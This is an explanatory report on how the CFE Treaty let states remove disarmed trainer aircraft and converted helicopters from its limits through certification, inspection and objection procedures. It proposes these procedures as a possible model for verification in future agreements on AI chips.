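# Certification Inspections for Reclassified Aircraft and Recategorized Helicopters under the CFE Treaty, and Their Use as a Model for AI Chips

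## How equipment could leave the CFE Treaty's limits without being destroyed

Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty) in Paris on November 19, 1990. It set ceilings on five kinds of heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and countries above the ceilings had to reduce their holdings. For most weapons this meant cutting, crushing or blowing them up. Owners of certain trainer aircraft and helicopters could instead remove the equipment that made the aircraft count, formally certify its removal, and keep flying them outside the ceilings. Other countries had the right to send inspectors to check. A future agreement limiting AI chips would raise a similar problem whenever a country wanted to remove a chip from its coverage and keep using it, so the procedure written for MiG trainers and Mi-8 helicopters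 may be useful there.

### What the treaty limited

Talks between the two alliances about cutting forces in Europe began in the 1970s and continued on and off for years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022). The negotiation that produced the treaty opened in Vienna in March 1989. The preamble, printed in the official British edition, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), lists three aims: to create a stable balance of forces at lower levels, to end disparities that threatened that balance and, "as a matter of high priority", to remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action.

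The negotiators divided the countries bound by the treaty, called States Parties, into two groups according to the alliance treaties they had signed. One group was the signatories of the Warsaw Treaty of 1955 (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union), and the other was the sixteen members of NATO. Each group was limited to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Anything that counted against these limits was called treaty-limited equipment.

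The ground weapons also had regional sub-ceilings, and part of each group's allowance of tanks, armored vehicles and guns could be held only in fenced storage sites, outside active units. Aircraft and helicopters each had one limit for the whole area and no storage category, so one parked in a hangar counted as much as one on the flight line. A few narrow exceptions, including museum pieces and items still in manufacture, applied to all five categories. Article VI also capped any single State Party at 5,150 combat aircraft and 1,500 attack helicopters. The stated aim was to keep any country from holding more than about a third of the total, though the caps come to nearly 38 percent. Within each group, the States Parties agreed how to divide the ceilings, and each notified all the others of its own maximum. Each had to shed roughly whatever it held above that maximum within 40 months of the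 treaty's entry into force on November 9, 1992.

By that date the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and the Soviet Union had broken up. Eight Soviet successor states, including Russia and Ukraine, had agreed in June 1992 to take on its treaty obligations, which brought the number of States Parties to 29. A later Adaptation Agreement would have introduced national ceilings, but NATO members declined to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. The treaty therefore kept its two groups of states from 1990, even though one had been defined by membership in the Warsaw Pact. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and later withdrew.

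### One airframe, two categories

Tanks were fairly easy to count. The treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armored vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 metric tons and has a gun of at least 75 millimeters on a fully rotating turret, and an observer can see most of that from the road. Aircraft were harder to count because two with the same airframe can differ in whether they are able to fight.

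The treaty defined a combat aircraft as a fixed-wing aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets", but it counted aircraft by type. The Protocol on Existing Types listed the combat aircraft types, and every model or version of a listed type counted toward the limit. The MiG-21U, the trainer version of the MiG-21 fighter, therefore counted even if it could not fire weapons. Aircraft on a separate list of primary trainers did not count, even though they could carry the limited armament needed for basic weapons training. Versions of the same aircraft could be on different lists, as with the Alpha Jet, whose A version was listed as a combat aircraft and E version as a primary trainer.

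The treaty let countries remove certain combat-capable trainer versions of Soviet combat aircraft from the combat aircraft limits by reclassifying them as unarmed trainers. Seven versions were eligible, the SU-15U, SU-17U, MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U and UIL-28, and the list was final. No State Party could reclassify more than 550 aircraft, of which at most 130 could be MiG-25Us. Since 550 is more than a tenth of the single-country ceiling of 5,150 combat aircraft, a country that used the whole allowance and cheated on it would have gained a sizeable hidden air force.

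Helicopters raised the problem in a different form, because the treaty limited only some armed helicopters. It defined an attack helicopter as one that could employ guided weapons and had an integrated fire control and aiming system for them. A combat support helicopter lacked that combination but could still carry guns, unguided rockets and cluster bombs. A helicopter carrying many rocket pods could therefore fall outside the limits while another of the same type, with fewer visible weapons, fell inside them.

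The treaty divided attack helicopters into specialized and multi-purpose types. Specialized attack helicopters, such as the American AH-64 Apache and the Soviet Mi-24, were built mainly to use guided weapons. They all counted toward the limits, except for up to 100 Soviet Mi-24Rs and Mi-24Ks equipped for reconnaissance, spotting or sampling for chemical, biological and radiological agents. Multi-purpose attack helicopters were general-purpose helicopters fitted with guided weapons. Many types, including the Mi-8, BO-105, A-109 and OH-58 Kiowa, are on both the multi-purpose attack list and the combat support list. A State Party with both versions of a type had to count every helicopter with any of the guided-weapon features, but could leave out those with none. It could also move helicopters from the multi-purpose attack category to the combat support category through recategorization, the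 helicopter counterpart of reclassification. The treaty did not limit how many helicopters a State Party could recategorize.

Counting aircraft and helicopters from outside could not verify that they qualified to leave the treaty's limits. On signing, the States Parties exchanged photographs of every type from the side, top and front, but they needed no separate pictures for versions with "no significant externally observable differences" from the model chosen to represent the type. The negotiators evidently expected such versions to exist. Satellites could count the Mi-8s on an airfield. Inspectors on a routine visit could walk up to them, but their access to equipment in general went only as far as they needed to confirm by eye its number and its type, model or version. A missing launch rail might give some clue, but weapon selection panels, aiming units and wiring are inside.

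The treaty does not record how the negotiators weighed the alternatives, so one can only infer their reasoning from the rules. Counting every airframe as armed would have been simple to verify, but trainers and utility helicopters that could not fight would have counted toward a country's limits unless it scrapped them. Accepting the owner's word would have left several hundred aircraft unverified. Certification is a compromise in which the owner keeps the airframe but opens it for inspection.

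### The place of certification among the ways of reducing

"Reduction" is the treaty's term for taking an item out of the count by an approved procedure. Article VIII lists every approved procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a US commentary on the treaty, states explicitly that no other method could be used to meet the ceilings.

| Treaty-limited equipment | Destruction or another final use | Change that kept it in military service |
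|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Destruction, conversion to civilian vehicles, static display, use as ground targets | None |
| Armored combat vehicles | Destruction, conversion to civilian vehicles, static display, use as ground targets | Modification of one type of personnel carrier, the MT-LB |
| Artillery | Destruction, static display, use as ground targets (self-propelled guns only) | None |
| Combat aircraft | Destruction, static display, use for ground instruction | Reclassification of the seven listed trainer versions |
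| Specialized attack helicopters | Destruction, static display, use for ground instruction | None |
| Multi-purpose attack helicopters | Destruction, static display, use for ground instruction | Recategorization as combat support helicopters |

The treaty's destruction procedures were specific and left little room for dispute. An owner could destroy a combat aircraft by cutting the fuselage into three pieces, with one cut just forward of the cockpit and another through the central wing section. The cuts could not follow the assembly joints, where the pieces might be rejoined. The owner could also crush the fuselage until its height, width or length had shrunk by at least 30 percent, or shoot the aircraft down as a target drone. The wings were exempt, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that several States Parties had insisted on the right to salvage them. An owner could destroy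 a helicopter by severing the tail boom and wrecking at least two of the transmission mounts.

The options in the middle column were mostly stricter than they sound. An aircraft kept on the ground for mechanics to practice on had to lose its engines or tail fin, or have its fuselage cut in two, and a State Party could use this route for no more than five percent of its maximum holding. Static display was capped at one percent or eight items, whichever was greater. Unless the protocol provided otherwise, all of these procedures had to preclude further use or restoration of the equipment for military purposes. The same commentary calls this provision critical because it gave States Parties a general test to apply where the detailed procedures left room for doubt.

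Reclassification and recategorization have their own protocols and a much narrower standard. A reclassified trainer had to be unable to use any weapon system or to operate electronic warfare or reconnaissance systems, and a recategorized helicopter had to be unable to use guided weapons. Both could remain military aircraft. After certification, the owner told the other States Parties which unit would receive each aircraft, and it returned to service there. The closest parallel is the rule for the MT-LB, a lightly armored carrier that could leave the limits after its owner had removed the left-hand troop seats and welded the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six points or more, so that an infantry squad no longer fit inside.

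A certified aircraft could still fly, and its owner might refit the equipment it had removed, so the negotiators attached two conditions that were unnecessary for destroyed aircraft. First, the aircraft counted against the treaty's ceilings until certification was complete. Second, it remained subject to reporting and inspection afterward. The annual data that States Parties exchanged had a separate column for reclassified trainers.

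Some of the listed trainers and some multi-purpose helicopters had never had the components that had to be removed from the others. The owner could skip disarming these and go straight to certification. This suggests that removing parts made an airframe eligible for certification, but its status changed because of the formal finding that the parts were absent.

### Who certified, and who could check

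Under both protocols, the State Party that wanted to remove an aircraft or helicopter from the treaty's limits certified it itself, at a certification site it had named to all the others in advance. There was no international agency to take part. The other States Parties had the right to inspect but did not have to. Certification was complete "regardless of whether any State Party exercises the certification inspection rights", provided that nobody formally notified an ambiguity, the treaty's word for a doubt about the process, within a fixed period afterward.

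A certification inspection was one of four kinds of inspection under the Protocol on Inspection. In a declared site inspection, the routine kind, inspectors visited a listed location, chose a unit or facility there that held treaty-limited equipment (an object of verification), and compared what they found with the numbers its owner had reported. In a challenge inspection, they could pick any other area of up to 65 square kilometers within the treaty's territory, but the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no treaty-limited equipment. In a reduction inspection, they could watch the destruction of weapons at a reduction site from beginning to end. If the owner was converting tanks or armored vehicles to civilian use, however, they could see only the disabling cuts and the finished vehicle. In a certification inspection, they had up to two days at the certification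 site to examine the aircraft or helicopters that the owner declared free of the prohibited components.

The four types of inspection differed in whether they counted against a quota. In the treaty's final, open-ended phase, each State Party had to accept a yearly number of declared site inspections equal to 15 percent of its objects of verification, and challenge inspections counted against the same quota. Reduction and certification inspections had no quota, and the host could not refuse them. A government that distrusted a particular batch of MiG-23Us could therefore send a team to every certification of that type without giving up any inspections of tank regiments, though it still had to find the inspectors and pay for their travel to the border.

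One weakness was that the host did not have to accept more than one inspection team at a time at each certification site, so in principle an ally could have taken the slot and overlooked violations. The limit of five inspections a year within a State Party's own group covered only declared site and challenge inspections. For certification, the safeguard was a general rule in Article XIV that barred States Parties from inspecting members of their own group in order to elude the objectives of verification. Proving that motive would have been difficult. Mixed teams were a more practical remedy, since inspectors from several States Parties could serve together.

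An escort team from the inspected state met the inspectors on arrival, accompanied them and assisted them. When inspectors at a certification site wanted an access panel removed, they asked the escorts to do it. The escorts also countersigned the inspection report and could add written comments.

Disputes that the two teams could not settle on the spot could go to the Joint Consultative Group, a body of all the States Parties that met in Vienna and dealt with questions of compliance and interpretation. Its proceedings were confidential unless it decided otherwise. It worked by consensus, so any state could block a decision, including the owner of the disputed aircraft. Blocking would have gained the owner little, because an unresolved ambiguity left the certification incomplete and the aircraft still counted toward the owner's treaty limits.

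## What had to be removed before an aircraft or helicopter was certified

Owners had to remove equipment from both MiG-21U trainers and missile-carrying Mi-8 helicopters before certification, but in very different amounts. The treaty calls the work on trainers "total disarming" and the work on helicopters "conversion", and each has its own protocol.

### The two removal standards

| | Trainer aircraft | Multi-purpose attack helicopters |
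|---|---|---|
| Required result | Unable to use any weapon system or to operate electronic warfare or reconnaissance systems | Unable to use guided weapons |
| Weapon mounts | Remove fittings made specifically for weapons, including launchers | Remove fittings made specifically for guided weapons |
| Weapon controls | Remove units and panels for selecting, arming and firing weapons | Remove integrated fire control systems for guided weapons |
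| Aiming equipment | Remove, unless integral to navigation and flight control | Remove integrated aiming systems for guided weapons |
| Electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment | Remove units, panels and antennas | No requirement |
| Wiring | Remove or, where that is not technically practicable, cut out sections in accessible areas | Remove along with the fire control and aiming systems |
| Mounts built into the airframe | Disable for weapons, electronic warfare and reconnaissance | Disable for guided weapons |

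Each standard follows from the definition of the category that the aircraft was leaving. In the treaty text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, "combat aircraft" includes versions of a fighter or bomber that do reconnaissance or electronic warfare, as well as those that carry weapons. A trainer that had lost its missile rails but kept a reconnaissance camera would therefore still have been equipped for a combat aircraft's role. The definition of an attack helicopter depends only on guided weapons and their integrated fire control and aiming system, which finds the target and directs the weapon to it, so only these had to be removed.

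Conversion required the owner to remove both the guided-weapon mounts and the fire control system, even though a helicopter missing either one would no longer have met the definition of an attack helicopter. This made rearming harder, because the owner would have had to restore both. An inspector who found either one would also have had grounds to object.

### Mounts, sights and wiring

A hardpoint is a reinforced place on the wing or fuselage where an aircraft can carry a load. The owner had to take off any removable hardpoint made specially for weapons. Some hardpoints are part of the structure, and removing one might mean cutting into the wing. Owners could leave these in place if they made them unusable for weapons. They could also keep general-purpose hardpoints, which might carry either a fuel tank or a bomb, if they disabled any parts that served only the prohibited equipment. Both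 protocols have these rules, but the helicopter protocol applies them only to guided weapons. A helicopter pylon that could hold either an anti-tank missile or a pod of unguided rockets lost its missile fittings and kept the rest.

Neither protocol specifies how to make a built-in hardpoint unusable. An owner could presumably weld it, fill it or cut off its lugs. The negotiators were more exact about equipment that was to be immobilized. One approved way to put a tank on static display was to remove the engine and damage its mounts "so that these pieces cannot be refitted". An owner who kept a combat aircraft for ground instruction could leave the fuselage whole only if it mutilated the mounting points of the engines or the tail fin. Nothing comparable applied to the brackets and bays of a certified trainer. The protocols also did not require the owner to destroy or account for the components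 it removed, so it could store a set of launch rails or fit them to another aircraft of the same type that still counted against its ceiling.

Trainers could keep some equipment that helped to aim weapons, because the owner had to remove aiming and weapon guidance units only if they were "not integral to navigation and flight control systems". Without this exception, disarming an aircraft might have meant removing instruments that the pilot needed to fly. The protocol gives no examples, but a display that shows both the aircraft's attitude and an aiming mark would be an obvious candidate, and a radar or gyroscope that serves both the navigation system and the bombsight might be another.

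The exception for "integral" equipment covered only aiming and guidance units, which limited what an owner could keep by interpreting the word broadly. The owner had to remove weapon selection panels, firing units and electronic warfare sets, whatever else they were connected to. Even if a sight stayed in the cockpit, the aircraft as a whole had to be incapable of using weapons.

The helicopter protocol has no such exception for navigation. It also requires removal of the wiring for guided-weapon fire control and aiming, and does not allow sections to be cut out instead. It is therefore stricter than the trainer protocol on both points, though narrower in scope. A gunsight could stay, but apparently not a single system that aimed both a cannon and guided missiles, although the protocol does not address shared systems directly.

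Weapon circuits can run through closed parts of an aircraft's structure alongside circuits needed for flight, so pulling them out might mean dismantling the airframe. For trainers, the owner could therefore cut out lengths of wire where removal was not technically practicable. The cuts had to be in accessible areas, which made the gaps easier for an inspector to find but would also have made the circuit easier to splice back together.

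### Which aircraft and helicopters were eligible

The treaty does not define "combat-capable trainer aircraft", its term for the seven versions that qualified for reclassification. According to the Federation of American Scientists, negotiators first agreed in general that two-cockpit versions of single-cockpit aircraft could be candidates, then bargained over the list.

All seven models on the list came from the Warsaw Pact side. NATO members mostly trained their fighter pilots on two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16, which could fight as well as any other F-16. They could have listed these aircraft, but considered them too valuable to disarm. The Soviet trainers were two-seat versions of older aircraft with limited combat capability, so their owners gave up little by disarming them, and the disarming was probably easier to check. In a modern fighter, the same computers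 and displays often serve both flying and fighting, so an inspector would have had more trouble confirming that only the fighting functions had been removed, a problem that never arose with the listed trainers.

The list of seven aircraft models eligible for reclassification was fixed, so adding a two-seat version of a newer fighter would have required amending the treaty. By contrast, the States Parties could agree in the Joint Consultative Group to add to the list of tanks and armored vehicles that owners could convert to civilian use, and they were supposed to update the lists of existing weapon types periodically.

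The treaty contains no explanation for the separate limit of 130 on MiG-25Us. The overall cap of 550 trainers per State Party applied to the combined total of aircraft that the owner had disarmed and those that had nothing to remove. Each owner had to declare in advance how many of each model it planned to put through each process.

Owners could reclassify trainers only within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force, the same period in which they had to complete their reductions. A MiG-23U that had not been reclassified by then still counted as a combat aircraft, even if its owner later removed every weapon component.

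The rules for helicopters set no closed list of models, numerical cap or separate time window. Any helicopter in the multi-purpose attack category was eligible, including types that entered service after the treaty was signed. Conversions that counted toward the reductions a State Party owed had to meet the general 40-month deadline, but the helicopter protocol did not prevent owners from converting more helicopters afterward. Specialized attack helicopters were ineligible, so an Apache still counted as one even without missiles or sights.

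The treaty contains no explanation for treating the two so differently. One plausible reason is that combat support helicopters were already an ordinary category in both alliances, while the category of unarmed trainers existed only for the seven listed models. The negotiators may also have worried more about a hidden reserve of jets than of helicopters. A cap and a closing date limited how much one side could gain if certification proved unreliable.

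Unlike the trainer protocol, the helicopter protocol required every helicopter being recategorized to carry its original manufacturer's serial number, permanently stamped in a main structural member of the airframe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* gives the purpose as making inspection and verification easier. An owner could easily have moved a metal plate from one helicopter to another, but a number stamped in the structure would have made it much harder to certify a clean Mi-8 and then pass off an armed one as the same machine. Owners also had to report the serial numbers of certified trainers, but the trainer protocol did not specify where on the aircraft the number should be.

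### Certification alone

Owners with nothing to remove could use certification alone, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as the procedure for trainers that had never carried weapons. The protocol's wording is slightly wider, covering any trainer without the prohibited components, whatever its history. Read literally, it would have let an owner remove those components beforehand and then present the trainer for certification alone. The owner would have gained little, since the components had to be absent in either case.

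Trainers that had never been armed went through the same certification process, with the same notices from the owner and the same rights for other States Parties to inspect and object. When an owner disarmed a trainer, it supplied photographs of the prohibited components in place and of the same positions after their removal. The owner could not take "before" photographs of a trainer that had never been armed, so the protocol required it, the first time it certified such an aircraft, to send the technical information for an armed model or version of the same type. Inspectors could then learn where the weapon panels would have been and what they would have looked like.

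Some attack helicopters needed certification but had no guided-weapon equipment to remove. This was partly because a State Party could choose to count a model as an attack helicopter even if it had no guided-weapon capability, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The State Party still had to certify such a helicopter if it later wanted to move it out of the treaty's limits.

An owner did not have to certify a helicopter that it had declared a combat support helicopter from the start. Trainer aircraft, however, counted toward the treaty's limits, armed or not, until their owner certified them.

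### The advance technical information

At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model, the owner had to send the other States Parties a technical description of the planned work. It included a basic block diagram of the major components of the weapon, electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems, showing what each component did and how they were connected. It also included a general description of the disarming process, a list of the components to be removed, and two photographs for each listed component, one showing it in position and the other showing the same position after removal.

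According to the Federation of American Scientists, the information was meant to let other states judge in advance whether the planned disarming was adequate, and to make the later inspection easier. The block diagram was the more useful part for judging adequacy. An engineer in another country could trace the path from the pilot's weapon selector through the firing units to the launcher, and check each component on it against the removal list. If a component on the path was missing from the list, the owner needed a reason for keeping it, such as that the pilot used it to navigate. The engineer could check that claim against the diagram, because an aiming unit with no link to the navigation or flight controls was unlikely to be integral to them.

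The photographs were more useful at the certification site. The "before" picture showed inspectors what should have been removed, and the "after" picture showed what should be in its place, perhaps an empty bracket or a bare panel. Without the pictures, an inspector looking into an unfamiliar aircraft's equipment bay might not have known whether anything was missing.

The owner had to send the "after" pictures before it disarmed the first aircraft, but it could take them only once it had removed the components from an aircraft. The protocol does not address this apparent conflict. Presumably the owner stripped a sample aircraft beforehand and did not count that as its first formal disarming.

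Each set of information covered a whole model, so it could not show how an individual aircraft had been modified during its service. The negotiators also left the quality of the component photographs to the owner, although a close-up is much harder to interpret without scale or context. For the exterior photographs that States Parties exchanged when they signed the treaty, the negotiators had specified black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimeters, with a measuring gauge beside the object and the object filling at least 80 percent of the frame in one direction.

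The most serious limit was that the owner produced the diagram, the removal list and the photographs. If it left a firing unit off the diagram, the unit would probably be missing from the other two as well, and inspectors would have had no picture to prompt them to look for it. Some states may have had a way to check. Germany took over East German equipment when it reunified in October 1990, and the Federation of American Scientists says this may have included some of the listed trainers. Several countries on the Warsaw Pact side also flew Soviet aircraft. A government with its own MiG-21U could compare a Soviet diagram with the actual wiring, but the treaty did not rely on this.

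For helicopters, the package had the same three parts, but the diagram had to show only the fire control and aiming systems for guided weapons and the equipment for attaching those weapons. Inspectors therefore received no diagram of the gun and rocket systems that the helicopter could keep, although they were most likely to confuse those systems with the prohibited ones. A State Party that declared both attack and combat support versions of one type also had to provide the package, even if it planned no conversions.

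### A fixed result and a free choice of method

Both protocols let each State Party use "whatever technological means it deems necessary" to remove the equipment. The rules for destroying weapons allow similar freedom. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* explains that an owner could use either plastic explosive or TNT, as long as the weapon ended up in the required state. A Federation of American Scientists history of the on-site inspections reports that inspectors watching reductions also cared about the final result and left questions of technique to the negotiators and the Joint Consultative Group.

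Owners had more freedom with certified aircraft. Other states could send inspectors to watch an owner cut up a tank, but they had no right to watch it disarm a trainer or convert a helicopter. They saw only the finished aircraft at the certification site. This let the owner do the work in its own workshops and on its own schedule, without admitting foreign officers. It also spared the other states from posting inspectors for the weeks or months that several hundred aircraft might take.

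The protocols required the owner to make the aircraft incapable of using certain systems by removing listed components. Locking a trainer's weapon panel might have prevented it from firing just as well as removing the panel, but it would not have met the standard. Parts that were hard to remove, such as built-in hardpoints and inaccessible wiring, were exceptions, but the owner still had to physically alter them. Requiring removal made sense because inspectors arrived after the work was done. They could see that a box was missing, but to confirm that a box still in place no longer worked, they would have had to understand and test it. The distinction between removing a component and disabling it would matter a great deal for AI chips, because a manufacturer can often turn off a function without taking anything out.

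Because inspectors checked only the result, they could establish that the listed components were gone, but not whether the owner had added something else while the aircraft was in the workshop, such as a second firing circuit hidden behind a fuel tank. This may have been a small risk for an old trainer, since a weapon still needed a visible external mount.

### What a converted helicopter could still do

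A converted helicopter remained a combat helicopter, and the treaty set no limit on how many guns, unguided rockets and bombs it could carry. The Federation of American Scientists points out that conversion was not meant to produce an unarmed helicopter.

A converted Mi-8 could therefore still fire rockets at infantry, trucks or artillery positions, and drop bombs on them. It could also carry equipment for reconnaissance or electronic warfare, which a reclassified trainer could not. It could no longer guide a missile onto a single tank or aircraft, the ability that made attack helicopters dangerous to an armored force. This loss might hardly have mattered against troops in the open. But the treaty was meant to prevent surprise attack and large-scale offensives, and the negotiators evidently judged that guided weapons were the only part of a helicopter's armament worth counting for that purpose.

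The narrower standard made the inspectors' task harder. Some weapon panels, sights and wiring were allowed on a converted helicopter, so inspectors had to work out whether a particular component served a rocket pod or a missile. They did not need to make that distinction on a disarmed trainer, where any weapon component was a violation.

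## Notices, deadlines and objections

A MiG-21U still counted as a combat aircraft after its owner had removed its weapons equipment. To take it out of the count, the owner had to send every other State Party three notices: technical information about the model, an announcement of the coming certification, and a report that the certification was over. The other states then had 30 days to object. Most of the process was spent waiting, and a single objection could keep the aircraft in the count indefinitely.

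### The notices in order

For trainers, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* required the owner to send the technical information at least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of a model. The owner sent it only once per model, so later batches of MiG-23Us did not have to wait another six weeks.

The 42-day wait did not apply to two groups of aircraft. The first was helicopters of a type that the owner had declared in both attack and combat support versions. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* let the owner send the information for these when the treaty entered into force and then convert them at any time. The second was trainer aircraft that had never carried weapons. These had no minimum lead time, so other governments might have received the diagram of an armed version only days before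 their inspectors needed it.

The six weeks gave other governments time to study the owner's plan but no formal right to reject it. Saying nothing did not commit them to accepting it, because under Article XIII of the treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office text), receiving a notice did not imply "validation or acceptance" of its contents. A government that had ignored a removal list in January could still object to the finished aircraft in April. Owners therefore had good reason to answer informal questions early, while the plan was still easy to change.

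The owning state had to announce a certification to all the other States Parties at least 15 days in advance. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, the announcement had to give the site and its geographic coordinates, the scheduled dates, the estimated number of aircraft or helicopters, their type and model, and the manufacturer's serial number of each one. It also had to name the unit or location each had come from and the one it would go to afterward, the border crossing or airport where inspectors should enter the country, and the date and time by which they had to be there.

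The serial numbers mattered most to inspectors because they fixed in advance which machines the owner was offering. The names of the old and new units were more useful to analysts at home. If a regiment had reported twelve MiG-21Us and sent eight to be certified, other states knew to expect four armed ones in that regiment afterward and where to look for the other eight.

The protocol did not limit how far ahead of a certification the owner could set the inspectors' arrival deadline. Read literally, it allowed an owner to announce a certification 15 days ahead and require inspectors to arrive within two days. No team could have met that deadline, because the inspecting state had to give 96 hours' notice of its own. This would plainly have violated the right to inspect without refusal, but the drafters could have ruled it out with one more sentence.

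The inspecting state's notice had to reach the owner at least 96 hours before the team expected to arrive. It gave the point of entry, the time and means of arrival, the languages the team would speak and use for its report, and a reference to the owner's announcement. It also gave each inspector's and crew member's full name, gender, date and place of birth, and passport number. All inspectors and crew members had to be on lists the States Parties had exchanged beforehand. A host could not refuse a certification inspection, but it could have any individual removed from another state's list without giving a reason.

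Routine and challenge inspections required only 36 hours' notice, and the inspecting state did not have to say in advance which site it would choose. Surprise mattered because a host with more warning could have hidden tanks. For certification inspections, the owner chose the place and date itself, so longer notice gave it no new chance to hide anything.

The owner had to acknowledge the inspecting state's notice within three hours and immediately send copies to all the other States Parties. The owner could limit a site to one team at a time, so a government that learned from its copy that another team was coming could ask to add its own people to that team. If the owner was certifying aircraft it had stationed in another country, the inspecting state had to notify both governments.

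An owner that could not receive the inspection team on schedule could move the team's entry by up to two hours either way, if it said so within 24 hours of the original notice. A team delayed by more than two hours had to name a new arrival time no more than six hours after the original one. A team on its own aircraft had to file a flight plan at least ten hours before entering the host's airspace, and the host had three hours to approve it.

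The owner had seven days after the certification to report it to all the other States Parties. The report gave the number, models and serial numbers of the certified machines, the units that would receive them, the site and the actual dates. The earlier announcement had given an estimate and a schedule, so comparing the two showed which aircraft had dropped out. An aircraft in the announcement but not in the report still counted as armed under the treaty.

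### A worked calendar

Suppose that a State Party plans to begin disarming its first MiG-21U on March 1 of a year that is not a leap year. It allows three weeks for the work on the first batch and sets aside two days for the certification. The arrival deadline of noon on March 21 is its own choice. If it takes the full seven days to report completion, and the others receive the report the same day, the calendar looks like this:

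| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| January 18 | Owner sends the technical information | At least 42 days before the first disarming |
| March 1 | Owner begins disarming the first aircraft | None |
| March 7 | Owner announces the certification | At least 15 days before it begins |
| March 17, noon | Last moment for another state to announce an inspection | At least 96 hours before arrival |
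| March 17, 3 p.m. | Owner has acknowledged that notice | Within 3 hours |
| March 21, noon | Inspectors reach the point of entry | Deadline set by the owner |
| March 22 | Certification begins | None |
| March 24 | Certification ends | Inspectors may stay up to two days |
| March 31 | Owner reports completion | Within 7 days |
| April 30 | Last day for objections | Within 30 days of receiving the report |

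If nobody objects, the certification is final on April 30, 102 days after the first notice. The owner controls 30 of those days: 21 for disarming, two for the certification and seven for the report. It cannot shorten the six-week wait at the beginning or the objection period at the end, which make up the other 72 days, so hiring more mechanics would save little time.

The next batch of MiG-21Us would move faster, because the other governments already have the technical information. The same schedule takes 54 days from the announcement to the end of the objection period. An owner that reported completion on the day the certification ended could cut this to 47 days.

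The March 7 announcement falls six days into the disarming, so the owner has to commit to a list of serial numbers before it knows whether the work will go smoothly. Other governments then have ten days, until March 17, to decide whether to inspect, assemble a team of up to nine and notify the owner. That is reasonable for one certification, but the deadline would have been harder to meet if several owners had scheduled certifications for the same week, which no rule prevented.

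The owner also had to fit these dates into the treaty's wider timetable. Each State Party had to complete at least 25 percent of its required reductions in each category within 16 months of entry into force, 60 percent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months. Reclassified trainers counted toward those totals, but destruction was quicker. Under Article VIII, a destroyed aircraft stopped counting against the treaty's limits once the owner had carried out the approved procedure and sent the required notice, with no objection period. An owner running late might therefore have preferred to destroy an old fighter rather than wait for a trainer to be cleared.

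### What silence meant

If no other state sent inspectors or objected in writing by April 30, the aircraft left the count without explicit approval.

Silence counted as consent, so only a government with a concern had to act. Requiring all 29 States Parties to agree would have been unworkable. Iceland, which has no armed forces, would have had to answer every notice about a MiG trainer, and a certification could have failed because one government overlooked a notice.

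The rule's weakness is that silence is hard to interpret. It might have meant that several governments had studied the diagrams and were satisfied, or that none had looked at them. Once the certification was over, the protocols gave states no right to a new visit to the site during the 30 days. A state that had not sent inspectors to the March certification had to rely on the technical information, its own intelligence and whatever other governments' inspectors would tell it.

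The period ran from the day a state received the completion report, but states did not have to confirm receipt. The requirement to acknowledge within three hours applied only to notices of inspection. Article XVII required all notices to be in writing and to go through official channels, including a communications network that the States Parties were to set up, so the dates would normally have been easy to establish. But the protocols offered no way to settle a dispute if a government claimed that a report had reached it a week late.

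The date the aircraft left the count is also slightly unclear. The trainer protocol treats reclassification as complete when the owner has finished the certification procedures, "provided that" no objection arrives within 30 days. This could mean that completion was backdated to March 31 once the 30 days had passed without an objection. The cautious reading is April 30, because the owner could not know before then whether anyone would object. The difference would have mattered only to an owner whose 30 days straddled one of the reduction deadlines.

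A government that found a problem in May could still raise it, because Article XVI let every State Party put any question about the treaty on the agenda of the Joint Consultative Group. But an objection in April would have kept the aircraft in the count during the argument, and by May the aircraft had already been removed. Once the objection period ended, the complaining government, rather than the aircraft's owner, was therefore at a disadvantage if the dispute went unresolved.

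### One state's objection

To stop a certification, a State Party had to notify all the others that it considered there was an ambiguity "relating to the certification and reclassification process". The helicopter protocol has the same rule. A state could object without having sent inspectors, giving reasons, producing evidence, saying what would satisfy it or getting support from any other state.

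The certification then stayed incomplete until "the matter relating to the ambiguity is resolved". The protocols set no deadline for this and do not say who decides that a matter is resolved. The objecting state could have resolved it most simply by withdrawing its objection, perhaps after a second look at the aircraft. The Joint Consultative Group could also consider the matter, but the objecting state could block any decision it disliked. Either way, the aircraft could not be removed from the count without that state's agreement.

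The US commentary on the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists warns that a State Party could "unilaterally delay and even prevent" a reclassification by raising an ambiguity and never resolving it. It offers only the Joint Consultative Group as a possible remedy. The American negotiators evidently knew they were creating a veto and accepted it.

The effect of an objection on the owner depended on how close the owner was to its ceiling. Take a country whose notified maximum is 300 combat aircraft and which holds 310, including 20 MiG-21Us that it has just disarmed. If no state objects, its count falls to 290, ten below its limit. If one state objects, its count stays at 310, and it must get rid of ten other aircraft before the 40 months are up. The 20 trainers can no longer fight but still take up places that armed aircraft could fill. The owner could instead destroy the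 trainers, which would end the dispute but waste the money spent on disarming them.

The timing of an objection mattered just as much, because the ceilings became binding only at the end of the 40 months. An objection in the first year would have been an irritation, but one in the last month could have forced the owner to choose between scrapping fighters and breaking the treaty. The right to reclassify trainers also expired at that deadline. The protocol does not specify what happened to a trainer that its owner had certified in time if an ambiguity about it was still unresolved by then. An objecting state might have argued that it could never be reclassified.

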